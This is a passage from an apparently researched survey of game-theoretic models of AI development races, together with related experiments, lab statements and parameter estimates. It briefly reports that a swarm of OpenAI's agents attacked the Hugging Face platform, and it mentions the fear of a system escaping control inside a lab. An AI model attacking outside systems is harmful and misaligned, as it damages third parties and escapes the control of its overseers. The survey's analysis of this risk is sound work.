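The condition compares two outcomes but doesn't determine which one the firms will reach. To study that, Fudenberg and Koh examine two strategy profiles. Under the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may race to a chosen distance above safety before it pauses to let its rival or safety catch up. Once level, the firms race if below the threshold, pace if on it, and pause if slightly above it. Far above it, they race, because waiting for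 safety would take too long. In the example with a 10 percent hazard, that happens once they are 1.6 years of development beyond the threshold. From there, a pause would have to last more than three years, with a 28 percent chance of disaster in the meantime.

The pacing profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium when joint pacing yields at least as high a payoff as joint racing, which in this case requires an effective hazard of at least 5 percent. Against a rival that always races, only a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, and only until the rival catches up. While it slows down, the leader gives up all of its extra growth, (1 − g)α, which is 20 percent a year. The racing profile therefore remains an equilibrium up to an effective hazard of 20 percent.

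| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium profiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% a year | 10 | 14.3 | racing |
| 10% a year | 10 | 6.7 | racing, pacing |
| 30% a year | 10 | 2.9 | pacing |

Between 5 and 20 percent, the game resembles a stag hunt in continuous time. This region's width is (1 − g)β, so it exists because each firm's progress hurts the other, and it widens as that harm grows. Even a small loss from slowing down alone can be enough to make a firm race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then has to race after all, gets 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

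Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would be 2 and 8 percent, and at a hazard of 10 percent the racing profile would no longer be an equilibrium. But g is fixed in this model, so no lab can speed up safety research.

Letting firms react to each other's past behavior does not make joint pacing easier to sustain, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. A threat to race forever after any departure from joint pacing works under exactly the same condition as before. When that condition fails, no threat works, because either firm can secure the racing payoff on its own.

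Letting firms react to the past can also make cooperation more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the discount rate plus the hazard is below α, firms in the middle region can sometimes do better than pacing by taking turns at risky development. The example meets this condition at a hazard of 10 percent. Two firms that cooperate perfectly might therefore agree on something less safe than pacing, since a disaster costs them only their profits.

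### Hidden internal models

So far each firm has seen its rival's true capability at every moment. In practice, labs use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, L. A new model becomes visible to the rival, and starts to produce profit and danger, only L years after the firm develops it.

A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing then has L years before its rival can respond. By then it leads by (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead until a disaster occurs, because both firms race from that point on. A longer lag makes the lead larger and the later punishment less important. The table gives the longest lag at which joint pacing is still a Nash equilibrium in the example.

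| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
| --- | --- |
| below 5% | none |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 2 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years |
| 15% | 8 years |
| 20% or more | any lag |

Labs' release histories suggest a lag closer to several months, which would prevent pacing only if the hazard were barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Other growth rates would change the table, but hidden models always do the most harm near the lower cutoff, where firms gain little from pacing. Joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

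Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal research. In the September model, earlier disclosure never makes pacing harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can destroy an agreement because each firm suspects that the other might never stop. The September model leaves out this suspicion, so a lab that opens its research to evaluators while its rivals still doubt its intentions may benefit less than the table implies.

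The assumption that a model is dangerous only after deployment is also doubtful. If the main fear is losing control of a system inside the lab, the hazard starts L years earlier, and a lab that races in secret endangers itself before it earns anything from its lead. That should make cheating somewhat less attractive than in the table.

### Warnings that a rival may not believe

In these models, both firms know how large the hazard is. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, drops this assumption. In its model, two labs each have a private system that warns of danger. Each lab decides whether to run a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

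One result is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs fear losing their place in the race and so set their risk threshold for acting too high. Even compelling warnings then fail to trigger joint action. Tan also expected warning shots to fail, but in his model the loss canceled out. In this model, labs may fail to act even when the danger matters to both.

The other result concerns whether a lab can trust its rival's warnings. A lab that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and the rival knows it. Suppose a danger is present 10 percent of the time, and a lab's system gives a warning in 90 percent of dangerous cases and 10 percent of safe ones. If the rival trusts the lab, a reported warning should raise its estimate of the danger to 50 percent. If it thinks the lab would invent a warning half the time when the system gave none, the same report should raise the estimate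 to only 16 percent. If the rival could also expose nine out of ten invented warnings, a report that passed its checks should raise the estimate to 41 percent.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they fit the paper's conclusion that a warning is most credible when rivals are nearly able to verify it themselves. This is awkward for a lab at the frontier, because the rivals that most need convincing may be too far behind to reproduce the evidence, and giving them the means to do so could help them catch up.

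### What a pause does to the danger

The models of development differ in what a lab gains by holding back.

| Model | What a lab chooses | Does holding back end the danger? | Can a lab speed up again? | What rivals see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | its split between speed and safety, once | no, it only makes doom less likely | no | nothing before they choose |
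| Fudenberg and Koh, July | when to stop | yes, once both have stopped | no | a stop, at once or after a delay |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September | its speed at every moment | yes, once safety catches up | yes | capabilities, at once or after deployment |

The third column matters most for predicting how labs respond to bad news. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models, a higher hazard favors restraint. In an extension of the July paper, they suppose instead that technology that has passed a certain point leaves a permanent hazard, which continues after every firm has stopped. A firm then stops when

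G ≤ λ′ ÷ (r + λ)

where λ′ is how fast the permanent hazard rises with technology and r is the discount rate. Suppose more development would raise profits at a rate of 30 percent a year and the permanent hazard by 10 percentage points a year, and r is 10 percent. If the hazard is already 10 percent, the right side is 0.5 and the firm stops. If the hazard is already 40 percent, the right side is 0.2 and the firm goes on. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect: the firm has so little future left to protect that more risk costs it little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites a similar finding for individuals by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing it.

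Frontier AI probably involves both kinds of hazard. A lab that halts training removes the chance that its next model escapes control, but people can still misuse or steal the models it already has. Evidence that the next model is dangerous should then make labs more willing to stop, while evidence that existing models have already made disaster likely could make them less willing.

Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms in the July model could resume after stopping, the upper bound of 3.5 years would no longer hold, because threats to resume could keep a race going past it. The same threats could also support an agreement to stop much earlier, nearer the point that is best for both firms.

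## How people, language models and labs behave, 2025 to 2026

The players in these models work out their best replies without error. Researchers have tested how people, and then language models, play one of the games.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 completed the task. They ran the races between June 2024 and July 2025. Each participant played a company racing one rival, in a version of the imitation model that Han and colleagues published in 2020. In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe step without seeing the other's choice.

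- A safe step moves a company forward by 1, an unsafe step by 1.5.
- Two safe companies earn 1 each in that round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so the average length is nine rounds.
- The company that is ahead at the end wins 100, worth £2. Tied companies get 50 each.
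- A winner, or a tied winner, may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance is the fraction of its steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

When the maximum risk is 60 percent, a company that wins with three unsafe steps out of nine has a 20 percent chance of losing everything. A company that loses the race keeps its small earnings and faces no setback.

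### What the players should do

Suppose each player can only be safe throughout or unsafe throughout. The expected payoffs then follow from the rules.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | stag hunt |

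None of the three treatments is a prisoner's dilemma in this simplified form. That would need a maximum risk between 13 and 51 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han add two plans that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With these plans available, always playing safe is never an equilibrium. In a nine-round race where the maximum chance of a setback is 90 percent, a rival that takes one unsafe step and then plays safe wins the whole prize against a player who is always safe, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

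Among the four plans, the equilibrium is to be unsafe from the start at 10 and 60 percent, and to start safe and then copy the other player at 90 percent. Two players who both start safe and copy never take a risk. Against an unsafe rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind, so it loses the prize but avoids the setback.

The 90 percent result depends on limiting players to four plans. Against a rival that starts safe and then copies, a player could stay safe for four rounds and take one unsafe step in round 5, when the race may end before the rival can respond. Under the rules above, this yields about 61, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

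### What people did

The study's evolutionary model has a population of players who tend to copy whichever of the four plans earns more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's predictions for the case where players copy success reliably. The observed figures cover round 2 onward.

| Maximum risk | Players analyzed | Unsafe choices, observed | Unsafe choices, predicted | Plan the model favors |
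| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% | always unsafe |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% | start unsafe, then copy |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% | start safe, then copy |

People responded to risk far less than the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison between 60 and 90 percent risk and found no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

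The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, after a revised model predicted a clearer contrast at low risk. The contrast appeared, but it is weak evidence for the model because the groups played at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans were 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. When the regressions control for nationality and other traits, the difference between treatments is no longer statistically significant.

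The evolutionary model comes close to the observed rates if its players copy successful plans only slightly more often than unsuccessful ones and sometimes switch plans at random. With the best-fitting parameters, a player who meets a plan that earns 50 more adopts it 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But players who picked among the four plans at random would be unsafe half the time, so a noisy enough version of the model will produce a rate near 56 percent whatever the incentives are. The model describes how risk changes the payoff to copying a rival, but it doesn't show that people play for that reason.

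### How much falling behind matters

The clearest pattern is that people followed their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, which corresponds to a rise in probability from 46 to 66 percent. Some of this probably reflects pairs in which both players were risk-takers anyway. In a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the effect after two safe moves is less than half as large as in the main regression and falls just short of statistical significance.

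The effect in the paper's title is smaller. When both players had been safe in the last round, each full step behind raised a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, for example from a probability of 50 percent to 57 percent. A single unsafe move by the rival opens a gap of only half a step, which would raise that 50 percent to about 54 percent. Among players who had been unsafe in the last round, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, position had no clear effect.

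The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore too strong. Fernández Domingos and Han call these analyses exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect. Where the pattern does appear, fear isn't needed to explain it, because a player who is behind faces a setback only if it catches up. The direction agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which a laggard that can see the gap takes fewer precautions than the leader.

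### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues reported results from seven language models playing the same game, each against a copy of itself. People were unsafe in 56 percent of their first five rounds. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 17 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano in 54 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

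GPT-5.4-nano is close to the human average, but it doesn't play like people, and the larger difference is in variety. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play in the first five rounds that together covered 87 percent of all players. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used two. Some models also reacted to risk much more sharply than people did. Opus was almost always unsafe at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 percent unsafe to 54 percent.

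Races with three to five companies used only two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of decisions with three, four and five companies, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. These results do not support the prediction that more competitors make a race more reckless, but they are a poor test of it. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding companies also makes safety unaffordable. The companies share a fixed income of 4 each round, in proportion to speed, and safe ones pay a cost of 1. If all are safe, each company earns 1 in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five.

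Simulated players are weak evidence about firms, mainly because their choices depend so much on the prompt. Telling a model that its executive was very cautious or very bold changed its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the group of seven. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent and got expected payoffs right only 17 percent. Its play also changed when the letters P and Q, which stood for safe and unsafe, swapped meanings. The larger models may well do better, but nobody has published the same check on them.

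The experiments share a more basic limit, which is that the risk is private. A player loses nothing when a rival has a setback, and can lose at most a few pounds. The disputed models are about a catastrophe that hits every lab at once. Without a shared loss, the experiments can't show whether making it bigger leads players to hold back, as Fudenberg and Koh conclude, or cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. The human experiment does support the assumption that players respond to each other's moves, which the one-shot models leave out.

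### What lab leaders say they would do

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Amodei said that an enforceable agreement to slow down together was very hard to get. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes the two as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

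The answers fit a stag hunt equally well. Chang didn't ask whether Google would keep racing after its rivals had stopped, the question that would distinguish the games.

By September the leaders were making proposals rather than answering a hypothetical. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. The plan that prompted this, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), has three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to one of them, giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The other two are common limits on the rate of progress, which need the other labs, and a global agreement, which needs other governments. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI and added that his company didn't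 have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

Anthropic unilaterally offered measures that make it easier to monitor, but made its speed conditional. Models in which labs set their pace according to what they can see of each other predict this. Being easier to monitor helps a lab in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. However, these measures slow a lab down very little, so a lab could also offer them for other reasons.

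One explanation is that Anthropic was ahead, and a slowdown tends to suit the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. This explanation partly agrees with the game models, because in the model by Roussel and colleagues the leader wants to pause at levels of danger where the laggard still races. It fits Altman and Elon Musk less well, since they agreed while they were behind.

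The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that all of them have the same reason, which is that heavy rules would keep out newcomers and hurt open models. The September statements are consistent with this. The July statement that gave Amodei's essay its name is harder to explain that way. In it, staff of rival labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026), and NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) put the total at more than 1,000 employees. Many of them presumably own shares in their companies, but a petition by researchers seems an unlikely way to form a cartel.

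Recruitment is another possible motive, and none of the models includes it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He concedes that this works best for a leading lab, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that a lab can also set an example from second place, so running both races at once is not worth it.

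The change between January and September also bears on Tan's prediction that a limited disaster won't slow a race unless it leads to new rules. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in early September started the public argument, wrote that such warning shots had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). By November Anthropic had evaluators at work inside the company, and the White House Accord recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. These developments change what labs say and who can watch them, but they don't yet amount to a measured drop in speed, so Tan's prediction still stands.

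### What labs have written down and done

Published safety policies explicitly let a lab's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 makes a similar allowance, on the ground that Anthropic would then be adding little to a danger that already existed.

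This is close to the reasoning in Tan's model, where a catastrophe doesn't affect a lab's decision if its rival will risk it anyway. It also fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally well. A more mundane explanation is that companies like to leave themselves a way out of any public promise. Amodei's November essay promises, without any such condition, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. None of the racing equilibria allows for that, but the promise requires nothing of Anthropic as long as he believes that AI can be built safely.

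Releases sometimes cluster. Between November 12 and 24, 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic each released a new leading model. If four labs each released one model every 90 days on unrelated dates, all four releases would fall within 12 days of each other in about 1 of every 100 quarters. The chance of this happening at least once in two years is about 7 percent, so coincidence is an unlikely but possible explanation. Choi and colleagues' race to the bottom would produce such clusters, as would Qi's model if its prediction held. In the classic preemption game, the second firm launches long after the first, so releases would not cluster. Labs would also release together, without reacting to each other, if they bought the same generation of chips and wanted to launch before the holidays.

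OpenAI's reaction to Google's progress is easier to see. It declared a "code red", according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), and released GPT-5.2 on December 11, about three weeks after Google's Gemini 3. Three weeks is too short to develop a frontier model, so the rivalry could have changed the launch date but hardly the research behind it. That supports the timing games more than the investment races. OpenAI also behaved more like Doraszelski's laggards, which work hard, than like the followers in Fudenberg and colleagues' first model, which quit.

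The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Nearly every game model in which labs trade safety for speed predicts shorter testing. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient and partly automated tests, which would shorten testing without making it worse. The length of testing can't show which explanation is right, but the number of serious flaws found after release might.

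Anthropic chose to wait when it restricted the release of Mythos, a decision that *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* in The Business Times attributes to cybersecurity threats. In most of the game models, waiting is a viable choice for a lab with a clear lead but not for one whose rival is weeks away. A restricted launch also suits a lab that lacks the chips to serve everyone.

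## Finding numbers for the parameters: from earlier industries to AI labs

How long a lab can reasonably spend testing a finished system depends on how far ahead it is and how much it would lose by coming second. Modeling this choice requires a number for each. Economists faced the same problem when studying the drug, disk drive and computer chip industries, where they could observe what firms did but not how much the firms valued winning.

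Spending figures alone don't show whether companies are racing, because the same events can lead all of them to spend more. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, had internal data on the research programs of ten large drug companies. If the companies were racing, each should have responded to its rivals' spending, but their spending was only weakly correlated once Cockburn and Henderson controlled for events that affected every company. AI labs have all raised their spending, but better chips and growing demand would have led them to do that without any rivalry.

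### How structural estimation works

In structural estimation, the researcher assumes that firms are playing a particular game, then looks for the payoffs that would have led them to act as they did.

1. Record the firms' choices, such as research spending, launch dates and exits.
2. Pick trial values for the unknown parameters and solve the game.
3. Compare the choices the game predicts with the real ones.
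4. Try other values, and keep those that come closest.

In a hypothetical example of the race with running costs from the early patent models, two rivals each spend $24 million a year. The researcher knows the cost of research and the discount rate but not the prize.

| Trial prize ($m) | Predicted spending per firm ($m a year) |
| --- | --- |
| 60 | 9 |
| 100 | 24 |
| 140 | 46 |

The researcher keeps $100 million as the estimate. When the data cover many firms and years, no single value fits every choice, and the researcher uses how far the value misses those choices to work out a margin of error.

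The estimate depends on the assumed game. If the researcher wrongly assumed that each firm had no rival, the same spending would imply a prize of about $310 million, because a firm without a rival needs a much larger prize to spend that much.

Igami (2017) used this method in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* to study why established makers of 5.25-inch hard drives were slower than newcomers to launch 3.5-inch drives. Using data from 1981 to 1998, he first estimated demand and production costs to calculate the profit from each kind of drive. He then found the innovation costs that best explained when firms innovated, entered or left. Finally, he removed one motive at a time and solved the game again. The established firms could innovate at lower cost and had strong reasons to preempt their rivals, but their new drives would have taken sales from their old ones. That loss explained at least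 57 percent of the gap between them and the newcomers.

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimated a game in which two chipmakers set prices and research spending while buyers decide when to upgrade. Goettler and Gordon chose parameters that made the simulated industry resemble the real one from 1993 to 2004, then simulated it without AMD. Intel would have improved its chips 4.2 percent faster, but higher prices would have cost buyers $12 billion a year. One reason for the faster improvement is that chips last for years, so a monopolist has to keep improving them to keep selling them. AI labs sell subscriptions and usage, so the result may not apply to them.

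Hill and Stein measured a prize more directly in *Scooped!* (2025). They used a public database of protein structures to find teams of biologists who were working on the same protein without knowing who would finish first. The teams that lost were 2.5 percent less likely to publish and 18 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received 20 percent fewer citations. In this field, a team that finishes second still gets much of the prize.

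Hill and Stein's companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), comes closest of these studies to testing the trade-off between speed and safety. Proteins that looked more important attracted more competition, and teams finished those projects faster but did lower-quality work. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Hill and Stein could measure this because the database contains thousands of projects, with dates and a standard quality score for each. There are only a few frontier AI labs, they have run one continuing race, and they have no agreed score for safety.

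### Leads and close rivals

Leads are among the easier parameters to measure, because benchmark scores are dated. For each open-weight model, which anyone can download, the AI engineer Sebastian Raschka finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports his results, in which DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind on release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier.

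Mozilla estimated from the length of tasks that models can complete that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, using data through September 1. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that this estimate compares models running in data centers. The best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top, a gap of more than four months. Both estimates also exclude models that closed labs have built but not released, so they probably understate the closed labs' lead.

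The order among the closed labs changes too often for one number to describe it, so a game model with a permanent leader would fit badly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi thought that Anthropic's models had slipped relative to OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026 and that Claude Opus 5.5 then put Anthropic back in front.

The number of close rivals in a model depends on how near a lab must be to the leader to count. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models that scored higher on a widely used composite index. A modeler who counts only labs level with the leader might use two, while one who counts every lab within four months of it would use at least three. The choice between measuring sales and measuring use also matters. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, closed providers took 96 percent of model revenue between May and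 September 2025. Yet by late that year, open models processed nearly a third of all tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

### Compute and how labs divide it

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of many of the inputs that race models use. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but there is little data after 2024. For a single lab, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) takes figures from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. These figures measure spending rather than chips,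 and Anthropic was growing unusually fast.

The prospectus also helps answer whether a firm can stop paying once a rival wins, a question from the first patent-race models. Zvi quotes a report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements over seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them. Muppidi and Hirsch mention one exception in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, a deal with SpaceX that Anthropic can end at 90 days' notice from 2027. Much of a lab's spending therefore looks like the up-front cost in Loury's model, where an extra rival mostly doesn't make each firm work harder. However, a lab that falls behind can still move its chips to serving customers.

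*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers and at least 66 percent on training, research and internal use. A year earlier, up to 44 percent went to customers. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI moved the other way, with research and development falling from about three-quarters of its compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. Only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments.

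The figure for safety is much less reliable. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute, using data from one week in 2026 and labels that staff applied as best they could. If research takes two-thirds of all compute, that is about 4 percent of the total. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so another lab could label the same work differently and report a very different share.

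In most race models the labs choose these shares, so a modeler should try to reproduce them instead of using them as inputs. A large research share is consistent with either a large prize or a modest prize and very productive research.

### What extra research buys

Cunningham and colleagues measure the productivity of research as a ratio:

return to research = growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

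Algorithmic efficiency rises when a lab needs less compute to reach the same capability. One estimate is that it triples each year. Research effort, which combines staff and computing power, also roughly triples each year, so the return (the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort) is about 1. Other estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs to tenfold for the whole development process. With the same growth in effort, the return would range from 0.8 to 2.1, using continuous growth rates. Effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

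Even an exact ratio would not show how much faster a lab gets this year if it doubles its research effort now, which a race model needs. The ratio combines that immediate gain with the effect of past discoveries on later ones. A return of 1 could mean that doubling effort doubles the pace and past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones. It could also mean that doubling effort raises the pace by only 41 percent and past discoveries make new ones easier. A lab that cut its research effort would lose much more speed in the first case.

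The same estimates help show whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it could if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 percent, and they think it is rising. But the 15 percent threshold assumes threefold growth in efficiency. At tenfold growth, with their other inputs unchanged, the threshold would be about 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate already exceeds. If progress did keep accelerating, a lab could stay three months behind while the capability gap grew, so the same lead in months may be worth much more later than it is today.

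### Discount rates and hidden models

The usual proxy for a firm's discount rate is the return its investors require. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, used 9.74 percent a year when he valued Anthropic in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Anthropic Really Worth?* (2026). Several investors told him this rate was too low for a company with such large commitments, as NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'* reports. Reported yields on junior debt linked to Anthropic fall on both sides of his rate, so they don't resolve the disagreement. Zvi puts them around 8.5 percent, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) puts them above 10 percent.

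Gan's race model uses a discount rate of 3 percent. Using 9.74 percent instead makes little difference over 18 months, when a dollar at the end is worth 87 cents today rather than 96. Over ten years the difference is large, at 39 cents rather than 74. Investors' rates also cover the risk that the business fails, which a race model may already count as the chance of losing. Anthropic's founders, who keep voting control after the share sale, decide how fast the company goes, and their patience could be quite different from a bondholder's.

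The lag between internal and public models has the least data of these timing inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, and the company released the model in March 2023, about seven months later. That is only one model, from long before labs released several a year. Staged releases also create two lags, one until selected partners get a model and another until everyone does. Labs could provide the missing data with little effort by publishing the date on which their own staff started using each model.

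### What being ahead is worth today

No lab has won the race yet, but labs have gained and lost ground, with visible effects on their revenue.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Growth fell from 147 percent to 45 percent in the quarter when, in Zvi's view, its models had fallen behind. At the earlier growth rate, third-quarter revenue would have been nearly $12 billion higher. That difference probably overstates the cost of falling behind for three months, because such fast growth was unlikely to last. Damodaran also blames the slowdown on a shortage of compute and customers' moves to cheaper open models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports.

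How much a lead is worth also depends on how easily customers switch. Five customers bring in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and many of its customers can cancel at any time. But customers who were already paying a year ago now spend about nine times as much, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The market is growing so fast that we can't tell from this figure how much of the increase reflects loyalty and how much reflects market growth.

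OpenRouter's data show switching more clearly. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that OpenRouter's customers used the top American and the top Chinese labs about equally in May 2026. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, raising the Chinese labs' share of the two groups' combined tokens from half to 64 percent. But token share is a poor measure of revenue share. A typical test task cost 4 cents with DeepSeek's best model and $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable. If 64 of every 100 tasks went to DeepSeek and 36 to Fable, DeepSeek would collect less than 3 percent of the revenue. The data are also limited to developers who chose a service built for switching.

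The price of a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-4 has fallen 50-fold in three years, from $20 to $0.40. Mozilla attributes much of this to the release of open rivals, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models. Competition surely helped, but lower costs alone would account for a 27-fold drop if algorithms became three times as efficient each year and running a model got cheaper at the same rate as training one. Anthropic said it preserved its margins when it made its models cheaper to use in September 2026, so a leader that cuts prices after a rival's release isn't necessarily giving up profit.

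In his valuation, Damodaran expects frontier models to earn margins of close to 40 percent and cheaper mass-market models about 10 percent. A lab in the top tier would then earn about 30 cents more on each dollar of sales, but this is his judgment about a future market, and several labs can be in the top tier at once.

Anthropic's choices suggest that it values research highly. It says customers want more compute than it has. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. If extra customers had paid as much as existing ones, each dollar of compute kept for research would have cost the company about $7 in sales. Extra customers would probably have paid less, which would make the loss smaller. Research also enlarges the market, so Anthropic accepted only part of the loss in order to come first.

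### How markets reacted to two rivals

Share prices are useful because they include expected future profits. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese model releases that came close to the frontier.

| Price change | After DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | After Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
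| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Anthropic (futures) | not traded | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not traded | −5.0% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

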